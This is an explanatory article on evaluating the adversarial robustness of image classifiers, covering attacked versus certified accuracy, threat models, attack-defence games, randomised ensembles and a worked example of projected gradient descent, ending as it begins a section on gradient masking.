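# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of neural networks: attack games, verification and what the results show

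## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of evidence about robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gets it wrong. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from driving, in which a small change to a traffic image switches a network's classification from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight". Adversarial robustness is the absence of such inputs within a stated distance of the inputs that a network gets right. One can evaluate it by searching for a failure, as an attacker would, or by proving that none exists within that distance.

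Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" after using an optimisation procedure to find changes, barely visible to people, that made networks misclassify images they had classified correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks and showed that a single quick calculation reliably produces such inputs.

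### The classifier, the margin and the distance

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and computes a score s(x, c) for every class c. It outputs the class with the highest score. For an image, the list holds one number per pixel and colour channel, usually between 0 and 1. The network computes the scores by alternating two operations, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) writes out in full. Each unit first adds up the values from the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight fixed in training, and adds a constant. It then applies an activation function to the sum u, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, u), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

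If y is the correct class for x, the margin is

m(x) = s(x, y) − max over c ≠ y of s(x, c).

The classification is correct only if the margin is positive, since a negative margin means that another class scores higher, and a tie counts as an error here. Robustness therefore depends on whether the margin stays positive as x moves.

How far x may move depends on how one measures the change. Write δ = x′ − x for the difference between the altered input and the original, with entries δ1 to δn. Three measures dominate the literature:

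- L∞ is the largest single change: max(|δ1|, …, |δn|).
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(δ1² + … + δn²).
- L0 is the number of entries that changed at all, however much they changed.

A change of (0.3, −0.4, 0) therefore has size 0.4 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 2 in L0. (L0 is not strictly a norm, though papers often call it one.) The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and it is meaningful only when the norm is specified. An L∞ radius of 8/255, a common choice for colour images, allows the attacker to change every value in an 8-bit image at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps.

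Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small steps can do harm using a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size w. If each input is shifted by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by ε × n × w. The L∞ size of the change is still ε, but its effect grows with the number of inputs, and even a small 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 of them.

With these pieces the main definitions are short. Suppose that x has a positive margin. An adversarial example for x at radius ε is a valid input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and m(x′) ≤ 0. The network is robust at x for radius ε if no such x′ exists. The maximum safe radius is the distance to the nearest failure:

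r(x) = the minimum of ‖x′ − x‖ over all valid x′ with m(x′) ≤ 0.

So the network is robust at x exactly when ε is smaller than r(x).

Some authors define robustness as an unchanged prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and points out that where a model is confidently wrong, a robustness guarantee shows only that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The paper brings in correctness when it discusses accuracy, whereas the definitions here require it from the start.

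Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs with a positive margin. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share whose margin stays positive under every allowed change, or equivalently the share with r(x) > ε. An input that the network misclassifies without any change counts as a failure at every radius. The two accuracies are equal at ε = 0, and robust accuracy never increases as ε grows.

### What a search can settle and what a proof can settle

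One bad point is enough to show that a network is not robust at x, whereas the claim that it is robust at x covers every point in the region. In an 8-bit colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a radius of 1/255 leaves each of the 3,072 values up to three options (one step down, no change, one step up). There can therefore be 3^3072 permitted images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is far too many to test one by one. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, describes the same asymmetry between an attacker, who needs to show one way to succeed, and a defender, who must prove that there is none.

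A single adversarial example proves that a network is not robust at the original input, and anyone can check it by running the network. The annual competition for verification tools relies on this. When two tools give conflicting results for an instance, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool that reported it also supplies a valid counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

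A failed search for adversarial examples proves nothing about the inputs it did not try. Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits show this. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images, two small networks made no errors. Noise three times as strong made them misclassify only 5% and 4.3% of the images. But distortions designed to cause errors reduced the accuracy of either network to zero, even though they averaged about 0.06, less than the weaker noise. A tester who relied on the weaker noise would have called both networks perfectly robust. Better search methods miss fewer adversarial examples, and the failure of a strong attack is some reason for confidence, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concede that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the worst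 case.

A proof covers every point in the region, including those no attack would try. Huang and colleagues' survey uses this guarantee to distinguish verification from testing and attack. But verification can also be inconclusive. *SoK* (2020), a review of certified robustness, observes that if a method cannot certify an input, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is. Only a complete verifier avoids this problem, because it settles every instance given enough time, but under a time limit it also leaves some instances unresolved.

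For a single input, an attack that succeeds at distance d shows that r(x) ≤ d, and a proof at radius ε shows that r(x) > ε. The two numbers can be far apart. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed exact radii for some small digit classifiers and compared them with the best lower bounds from proof methods that need less computation. In L∞ the best bound was less than half the true radius, so if a network was robust to changes of 0.1, those methods would have proved it robust only to changes of less than 0.05.

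The same reasoning carries over to a whole test set. Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which a given attack failed. Some of these may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the figure can be too high and never too low. Certified accuracy is the share that a verifier has proved robust. If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports "robust" when an adversarial example exists, this figure can be too low and never too high. Hence

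certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) derives the two inner inequalities in this way, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean, attacked and certified accuracy side by side. The chain holds only if all the figures refer to the same network, test inputs, norm and ε. For example, an attacked accuracy and a certified accuracy measured on different samples of images are not upper and lower bounds on the same quantity.

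Tjeng and colleagues' results show how far apart the upper and lower bounds can be. They first ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly follows the network's gradient towards higher error. They then ran a complete verifier with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The verifier found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which lowers the upper bound, and it proved other images robust. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. All radii are in L∞.

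| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Upper bound after the verifier's search | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained for provability | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| Convolutional, trained for provability | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% |
| Convolutional, trained on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 99.04% | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
| One hidden layer, trained for provability | 0.1 | 95.82% | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% |

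In the first two rows the upper and lower bounds are equal, so robust accuracy on the test set is known exactly. PGD alone gave a very close estimate at a radius of 0.1, but at 0.4 it would have overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points. In the last row more than 16 per cent of the images remain undecided, and all, some or none of them may be robust.

The networks in the first and third rows have the same architecture, and their accuracies under PGD differ by a hundredth of a percentage point. Their certified accuracies differ by nearly three points, which shows that the first network is easier to verify, but not that it is more robust. The third network's robust accuracy lies somewhere between 92.79% and 95.79%, and the first network's exact figure, 95.62%, falls inside that range. Brau and colleagues stress this distinction, noting that a model can be hard to fool yet offer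 no means of proving it, and that a simple linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have only tiny safe radii.

The more recent *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports the same kind of bracket, with a lower bound from verifiers and an upper bound from PGD, because exact robust accuracy is in general intractable to compute. For one network on 200 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, clean accuracy was 54%, two verifiers certified 50% and 49%, and 51% survived PGD. Using the higher certified figure, between 100 and 102 of the 200 images are robust. The bracket is tight, but it applies only to those 200 images. An estimate for other photographs would also have sampling error.

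The undecided inputs are not a random sample of the test set, which affects how to read some benchmark scores. For a set of tasks with vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, the 2026 competition used CIFAR-10 images. The proposers first removed every image that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, and every image that a simple verifier could easily prove robust. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. The share of these that a tool proves robust measures how well the tool handles hard cases, and is a poor guide to the network's certified accuracy on the whole test set.

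### A network with a known answer

For most networks nobody knows the true safe radius, which makes it hard to see how far a given method falls short of it. A network small enough to solve by hand removes the difficulty. Let it have two inputs, x1 and x2, which may take any real value, and two ReLU units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2).

The correct class has the constant score 1.5, and the only other class has the score h1 + h2. The margin is therefore

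m(x1, x2) = 1.5 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2).

The original input is (0, 0), where both units output zero and the margin is 1.5.

Now let the attacker move each input by at most ε, so that both x1 and x2 lie between −ε and ε. To make the margin as small as possible the attacker must make h1 + h2 as large as possible, and there are three situations to consider. If both units are active (their sums are positive), then h1 + h2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2ε. If only one is active, h1 + h2 equals either x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and neither can exceed 2ε. If neither is active, the total is zero. So h1 + h2 never exceeds 2ε, and the point (ε, 0) reaches that value. The smallest margin within L∞ distance ε is therefore exactly

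1.5 − 2ε.

This is positive for ε below 0.75 and reaches zero at 0.75, so the maximum safe radius is 0.75. One of the nearest adversarial examples is (0.75, 0), where both units output 0.75 and the scores tie.

That point changes only x1, so its L2 distance is also 0.75. This is the L2 radius, because a point's L∞ distance is never greater than its L2 distance, so no closer point can fail. The L0 radius is 1, since changing one input is enough. In L∞, any correct attack on this network must report a distance of at least 0.75, and a sound proof can only certify robustness at distances below 0.75.

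### Two meanings of "game"

Papers on robustness use the word "game" for two different things. In Wu and colleagues' work, it means a search method for a single input and a fixed network. In this feature-selection game, two players take turns, and neither defends the network. One picks a feature, which is a group of input dimensions such as a patch of an image, and the other changes values within it. When the players cooperate, the value of the game approximates the maximum safe radius with a bounded error.

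In the attack-defence game, the defender chooses the classifier and the attacker chooses changes to its inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem of minimising a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss, which grows as the classification gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximization for each input, and the defender picks weights that keep the resulting average loss low. After training, θ is fixed, so an evaluation concerns only the inner maximum.

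## Defining the game: what the attacker may do and who moves last

The inner maximum has no definite value until a threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget. The threat model should also state how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker moves after seeing the defence. These choices change the result even for a network small enough to solve by hand. The two-input network of the previous section fails at an L∞ distance of 0.75 when the attacker controls both inputs. If the attacker controls only x2, then x1 stays at zero, h1 + h2 equals |x2|, the margin is 1.5 − |x2|, and the network first fails at a distance of 1.5. At a radius of 1, the network is therefore robust to an attacker who controls only x2 but not to one who controls both inputs.

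### Rules that match a plausible attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) list the choices that define an attack game and try to match each with a realistic case in which someone would want to attack.

The attacker may aim for any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the best untargeted attack must succeed at least as often. Some papers nevertheless report higher accuracy against the untargeted attacker. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion, meaning that a defence appears more robust against a strictly more capable attacker, and they take it as a sign that the search for adversarial examples was incomplete.

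A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, perhaps with a cap on the number of queries. Robust accuracy ignores this difference because it depends only on whether a bad change exists, so it corresponds to an attacker with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power. Mądry and colleagues suggest a weaker standard, security against attackers who use only the network's gradients, and compare it to cryptographers' practice of considering only opponents with limited computing time. They give experimental evidence, but no proof, that such attackers will not do much better than PGD.

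The permitted changes are where Gilmer and colleagues disagree most with common practice. They distinguish five sets of rules.

| What the attacker may submit | Who picks the starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A version of an input that people cannot tell from the original | Chance | They found no convincing case |
| Any alteration that preserves the content | Chance | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
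| Any input that looks genuine to a person | The attacker | A banned visitor who disguises their face while guards look on |
| Any input that carries a required payload | The attacker | Spam, malware |
| Anything | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues counted more than fifty papers on defences whose rules fit none of these cases well. In these papers, the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and may change it by at most ε in some norm. The usual motivating example is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that such an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images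 it is a large change in all the usual norms.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how far robustness to norm-bounded changes carries over to other rules. They used a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken it under those rules. Gilmer's group left the strokes of each digit alone and changed the background pixels without limit. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of only six queries to cause an error. These results don't contradict the original measurement, because the changes lie far outside the 0.3 radius. But that measurement doesn't show that the classifier is protected against an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible.

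The norm-based figure is still useful as an upper limit. If small changes in the norm preserve the content of an image, then an attacker who may make any content-preserving change can make all of them, so robust accuracy against that attacker can be no higher than robust accuracy in the norm. A low figure therefore shows that a model is weak in both games, but a high figure shows robustness only in the narrower one. Gilmer and colleagues also grant that the norm rules have uses outside security. Goodfellow and colleagues originally meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to score, since a point very close to a labelled image can safely be given the same label.

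Another objection is that an attacker whose starting input is chosen by chance doesn't need to change it, and can just wait for one that the network already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works better against any defence that lowers clean accuracy. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument in a separate passage. He argues that the frequency of errors is the wrong measure for security, because an error that an attacker can find easily, repeat at will and reuse against other networks does more harm than a rare accidental one. He would set the balance between clean and robust accuracy by estimating how often an attacker will be present.

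The order of moves matters because an attacker who commits to a procedure without seeing the defender's network produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train a new network to handle. An attacker who moves last can design each change for the network in use. Gilmer and colleagues read most of the literature as claiming protection against attackers who move last. However, many papers on detecting adversarial inputs left the order unclear, and later attackers broke a number of those detectors by tailoring their changes to them.

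### Evaluation as the attacker's best response

Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula uses the order that is harder for the defender, who fixes the weights before the attacker sees them and picks a separate change for every input. If the formula counts errors instead of the training loss, the average inner maximum for fixed weights is one minus robust accuracy.

In game terms, an evaluator looks for the attacker's best response to a finished network and does not need to check whether the pair of choices is stable. An attacker who must choose before seeing the network can never do better than one who chooses afterwards, and often does worse. A test that uses only adversarial examples made for another network therefore tends to overstate robustness.

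Mądry and colleagues point out that a near-zero value of the formula would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network. This holds only if the value is the true maximum, rather than the largest value that a search found.

### When attacking and defending have costs

The formula describes a zero-sum game, in which the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. It also assumes that every input comes under attack and that attacking is free. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, drop these assumptions. In their game the attacker controls only some of the inputs and pays for each attack, the defender also loses from errors on ordinary inputs, and the two sides choose at the same time. If a share ρ of the inputs arrives under attack, the share that the network classifies correctly is

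(1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × accuracy under attack.

Defending usually lowers the first accuracy and raises the second. For one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) cut clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Samsinger and colleagues calculate that the undefended version would give more correct answers as long as fewer than about 17% of inputs were adversarial. If both versions cost the same to run, the break-even share is

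ρ* = Δc / (Δc + Δr),

with Δc for the clean accuracy that the defence gives up and Δr for the accuracy under attack that it gains. Figures from Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, make a convenient example. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 0.88 on clean images and 0.00 under a PGD attack, and their adversarially trained one scored 0.83 and 0.42. The break-even share is 0.05/0.47, or about 10.6%.

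The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that every error does the same harm. If an error on an attacked input does ten times the harm of an ordinary one, the defence reduces total harm once 4.2ρ exceeds 0.05(1 − ρ), which happens when ρ, the share of attacked inputs, reaches about 1.2%. Samsinger and colleagues think that the realistic share may be as low as 1% and that a defender might then sensibly leave the network undefended. That follows easily if all errors are equally harmful. With the tenfold weight, the two choices do nearly equal harm, and only the operator of a particular system can supply the right weight.

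On the other side, it pays to attack when the success rate exceeds

(c + L) / (G + L),

where c is the cost of one attempt, G the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. Take c = 0.7, G = 1 and L = 0. Attacks on Pinot and colleagues' undefended network succeed every time and so pay, while attacks on the defended one succeed 58% of the time and do not. If the defender always defends, the attacker stops. The defence then only costs clean accuracy, so the defender drops it, and the attacker comes back. The two settle only when both mix. The defender uses the undefended network two-sevenths of the time, which brings the attacker's success rate to exactly 70%, and the attacker hits 10.6% of all inputs, which leaves the defender indifferent between the networks. Samsinger and colleagues regard such expensive attacks as unusual. With cheap attempts and no punishment for failure the threshold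 is near zero, and a rational attacker always attacks.

Evaluators still need to find the attacker's best response when the game includes costs, because the calculation uses accuracy under attack as an input. If a weak search has inflated that accuracy, the defender will choose a defence that is not worth its cost.

### What randomness does to the equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Pinot and colleagues prove that the attack-defence game has no Nash equilibrium when both players must be deterministic. They assume two classes, a classifier that outputs the sign of a continuous function, and data that can occur anywhere in the input space with either label. The attacker may move each input by at most ε in L2 and incurs a small penalty for either the share of inputs moved or the average distance. They state that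 the results also hold for L∞.

The argument is easiest to follow when the penalty is on the share of inputs moved. Moving an input that cannot reach the decision boundary adds to the penalty and gains nothing, so the attacker moves only inputs within ε of the boundary and pushes them across. The strip next to the boundary on the positive side then contains no positive examples, and the defender's best reply is to relabel it as negative wherever negative examples occur. That shifts the boundary, so the attacker's old changes are no longer the best ones, and neither side ever has a reason to keep its current strategy.

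This proof depends on the penalty. Without it, the attacker loses nothing by moving every input as far as possible towards the boundary. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped classes on a line. Without a penalty, the defender's best boundary in this example stays where it was, so an equilibrium exists, though a trivial one.

Pinot and colleagues prove that no deterministic classifier is the best reply to the attack that best exploits it. Their conclusion that no deterministic defence can withstand every attack is broader than the theorem. A deterministic classifier may still have the lowest possible worst-case error, and a particular network may still be robust at particular inputs. In practice, the order of play matters because an attacker who moves last in this game does strictly better than one who moves first.

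In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) remove the penalty and let both players randomise. The defender picks a probability distribution over classifiers, and the attacker may move each input at random within distance ε, without changing its true label. Their theorem requires an input space in which closed balls are compact (ordinary n-dimensional space qualifies under any norm) and a loss that is non-negative, bounded, measurable and upper semi-continuous in the input. Upper semi-continuity means the loss at a point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby. For two classes, the plain count of errors meets this condition if the network is continuous and ties count as errors.

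Under these assumptions the order of play stops mattering:

min over mixtures of max over attacks = max over attacks of min over mixtures.

The two sides of this equation are equal, a property called a zero duality gap. Strictly, the "min" is a limit that the defender may approach without reaching, because an optimal attack always exists but an optimal mixture may not. The general result is therefore an approximate equilibrium, in which some mixture comes within any chosen tolerance of the limit. The theorem doesn't determine the accuracy at that point, which could be zero. Meunier and colleagues also show that the attacker gains nothing by randomising against a fixed mixture. An evaluator of a randomised defence can therefore look for one worst change per input, as with any other defence.

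### A game small enough to write down

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both classify an input correctly. An attacker can make one of two changes to the input: a, which causes only A to misclassify it, or b, which causes only B to misclassify it. In the table, 1 means a correct answer.

| | Change a | Change b |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier B | 1 | 0 |

A defender who always uses A scores 0, because the attacker responds with change a. Always using B also scores 0, because the attacker responds with change b. Suppose the defender instead uses A with probability p and B otherwise, drawing again for every query. The score of a randomised defence on an input is the probability of a correct answer under the worst change. That probability is 1 − p under change a and p under change b, so the score is the smaller of the two. It reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5. An attacker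 who chooses a and b with equal probability can hold any defender to 50%, so these two even mixtures form the equilibrium.

The 50% holds for a single try. If the attacker can resubmit the same changed input and the defender makes a new random draw each time, the chance of surviving ten tries is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They measured it on randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. With the usual 100 copies per prediction, the random version was less robust to a persistent attacker than a version that reused the same noise every time, and its accuracy kept falling with more tries.

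Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, but this has a drawback in the two-by-two game. If the defender draws once and keeps the result, an attacker gains nothing by repeating change a, but one who submits a and then b is certain to succeed by the second try. A white-box attacker needs only one try. As a compromise, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a procedure that draws several sets of random numbers in advance and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Voting works when each change fools well under half of the draws, but in this game each change fools half of them, so the vote is tied.

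The case for deterministic defences therefore depends on how real defences behave. For two of the three that Lucas and colleagues tested, the random and fixed versions were nearly equally robust in the settings normally used. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it again with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single pattern. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step. That seems right, but the 21-point drop from fresh noise to a single pattern is not negligible, and accuracy under attack does not show whether the fresh noise protected those images or only made the attack worse at finding adversarial changes that exist.

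Now add a change c that fools both classifiers.

| | Change a | Change b | Change c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every mixture scores 0. An evaluator who tries only a and b still reports 50%, because the evaluation omits the column that lowers the score to 0. Nothing in the report looks wrong, because the mixture is optimal for the changes tested and the arithmetic is correct.

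Real data sets contain inputs of both kinds, as does a small example from Meunier and colleagues. Half of the data sits at 0 on a line with a negative label, and a quarter sits at each of −1 and 1 with a positive label. The attacker may move a point by 1. One classifier answers "positive" only on the far left, the other only on the far right. Under attack, either classifier alone gets everything wrong, while the even mixture gets 25% right. The whole gain comes from the point at 0, because the attacker must push it either left or right and so fools only one classifier. The mixture gains nothing on the outer points, because the attacker moves them to 0, where both classifiers answer "negative".

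### The randomised ensemble that lost its lead

Pinot and colleagues also proved that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better against their penalised and deterministic attacker, and they built a defence on this idea. They trained one network adversarially, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. For each query, the system picks the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, at an L∞ radius of about 8/255, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26.

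Pinot and colleagues evaluated their defence carefully, using an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attack ran PGD for 100 steps on the loss averaged over both networks, using the exact probabilities to avoid sampling error. They also noted that their method provided no certified accuracy.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, traced the flaw to the averaging. A small example with two linear classifiers, A and B, shows the problem. Suppose the input is (0, 0), A is correct while 0.8 − x1 is positive, B is correct while 0.8 − x2 is positive, and the attacker may change the input by an L2 distance of up to 1. The change (1, 0) fools A and (0, 1) fools B, but fooling both would take a distance of at least 1.13, so the true accuracy of an even mixture under attack is 50%. With the usual logistic loss, however,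 the change that maximises the average loss is on the diagonal, at about (0.71, 0.71), where both margins are still 0.09 and neither classifier errs. An attack that finds this exact maximum therefore gives an accuracy of 100%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for mixtures of linear classifiers, each step of PGD on the average loss behaves like an attack on a single classifier that combines the members and need not be one of them. Their alternative, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. It adjusts the input perturbation to fool each member and keeps the adjustment if expected accuracy falls. Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that if the classifiers are linear and all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that lowers expected accuracy whenever one exists, though not necessarily the worst one. For deep networks, ARC relies on local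 linear approximations, and the proof does not apply.

They trained new mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' recipe and ran both attacks on them. All radii here are in the L∞ norm, and the adversarially trained network in each row is also the first member of that row's mixture.

| Network and data | ε | Adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, PGD on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
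| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row the mixture goes from well ahead of the single network to somewhat behind it. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the mixture's probabilities under ARC, and the best choice was always to use the adversarially trained network alone. This answers the objection that the single networks faced a different attack from the mixtures. The older attack also showed a hardness inversion when ten random restarts, which should have strengthened it, instead raised the ResNet-20 mixture's accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%. This would be expected if a better maximum of the average loss can be a worse attack.

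Three other networks, trained to have different weaknesses, come close to the matrix with the missing column. Each was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made for the others but had no resistance to examples made for itself. Attacking one network at a time would therefore leave an equal mixture of the three about 58% accurate. PGD on the average loss lowered the mixture's accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC lowered it to 14.88%, so many images must have had changes that fooled two or three of the networks at once.

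Their later paper explains when a mixture can help at all. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider any two classifiers with error rates η1 and η2 under attack. Let q be the share of inputs for which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single change that fools both. A mixture beats the better classifier if and only if

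q > |η1 − η2|,

and the best mixture is then the even one, with an error rate of (η1 + η2 − q)/2. In the two-by-two game η1, η2 and q are all 1, and the formula gives 50%. Adding change c makes q zero, and the advantage vanishes.

The condition is a serious problem for the 2020 defence, because the attacker can fool its second network on practically every input. Pinot and colleagues' own table gives an ordinarily trained network an accuracy of 0.00 under attack. The first network resists attack on at most 42% of images, and on those the attacker can fool the second network, leaving an accuracy of at most 0.8. On the remaining 58%, the attacker can fool the first network, leaving at most 0.2. The total accuracy cannot exceed 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 0.45, which rules out the reported 0.55. This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which penalises the attacker for every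 input moved, because the PGD attacker in the experiments faced no such penalty.

According to the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues had also broken the defence independently in 2022. Dbouk and Shanbhag used their condition to design BARRE, a new method for training mixtures. They report that its mixtures are about as robust as adversarially trained networks and conventional ensembles but use a fraction of the computation, since only one member runs per query. They note that q is hard to make large in practice, because a change that fools one network often fools another.

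## Attacking the network: what a failed search does and does not show

The attacker's best response to a finished network lies in a region with too many points to try one by one, so an evaluator needs a search method. Evaluators usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which produced most of the attacked accuracies given so far. On the two-input network, one can follow every step of PGD and see how it misses adversarial examples known to exist.

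### Projected gradient descent on the example network

For an L∞ radius, Mądry and colleagues write one step of PGD as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α × sign(∇L) ).

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1, −1 or 0, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value that has left the allowed region back to the region's edge. The attack then runs as follows.

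1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each input value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and check whether the network misclassifies any point on the way.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method is a single step of this kind with α equal to ε.

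Now let ε be 1 and let the loss be minus the margin. The smallest margin in the allowed region is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so adversarial examples exist. The attack takes ten steps of 0.25. The region is a square whose diagonals cut it into four equal triangles, and the outcome depends only on which triangle the attack starts in.

| Starting triangle | Active units | Direction of each step | Final margin |
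|---|---|---|---|
| Right | h1 and h2 | x1 up | −0.5 |
| Top | h1 | x1 up, x2 up | −0.5 |
| Bottom | h2 | x1 up, x2 down | −0.5 |
| Left | None | No movement | 1.5 |

From (0.2, 0.1), for example, the attack moves to (0.45, 0.1), then (0.7, 0.1), then (0.95, 0.1). The margin falls from 1.1 to 0.6, then 0.1, then −0.4, so the third step produces an adversarial example.

In the left triangle both units output zero, and a small move leaves them at zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays where it started. The original input (0, 0) is the corner where the triangles meet. Both sums are exactly zero there, so the gradient is also zero under the common convention that the derivative of max(0, u) at u = 0 is 0. If an evaluator starts PGD at the original input, it will stay there however many steps it runs. The evaluator would then report that the network survived PGD at a radius of 1, although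 its maximum safe radius is 0.75.

Extra starting points help even though extra steps do not. A random start lands in the left triangle, and therefore fails, with probability 1/4. Ten independent starts all fail with probability (1/4)^10, about one in a million. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

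For a large network, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to a failure, so ten restarts give no such guarantee. The best evidence that the share is usually high comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The highest-loss points the runs reached were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no outliers. Based on these runs, they think attackers who use only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist.

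Agreement between restarts is reassuring only if the attack is making progress. Ten starts in the left triangle would also agree, because none of them would move. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss climbed and then levelled off, which rules out a stuck attack as the explanation for the agreement on their networks.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. The left triangle is a small case of it. Masking can also come from how a network scales its scores, which does not affect where its adversarial examples are.

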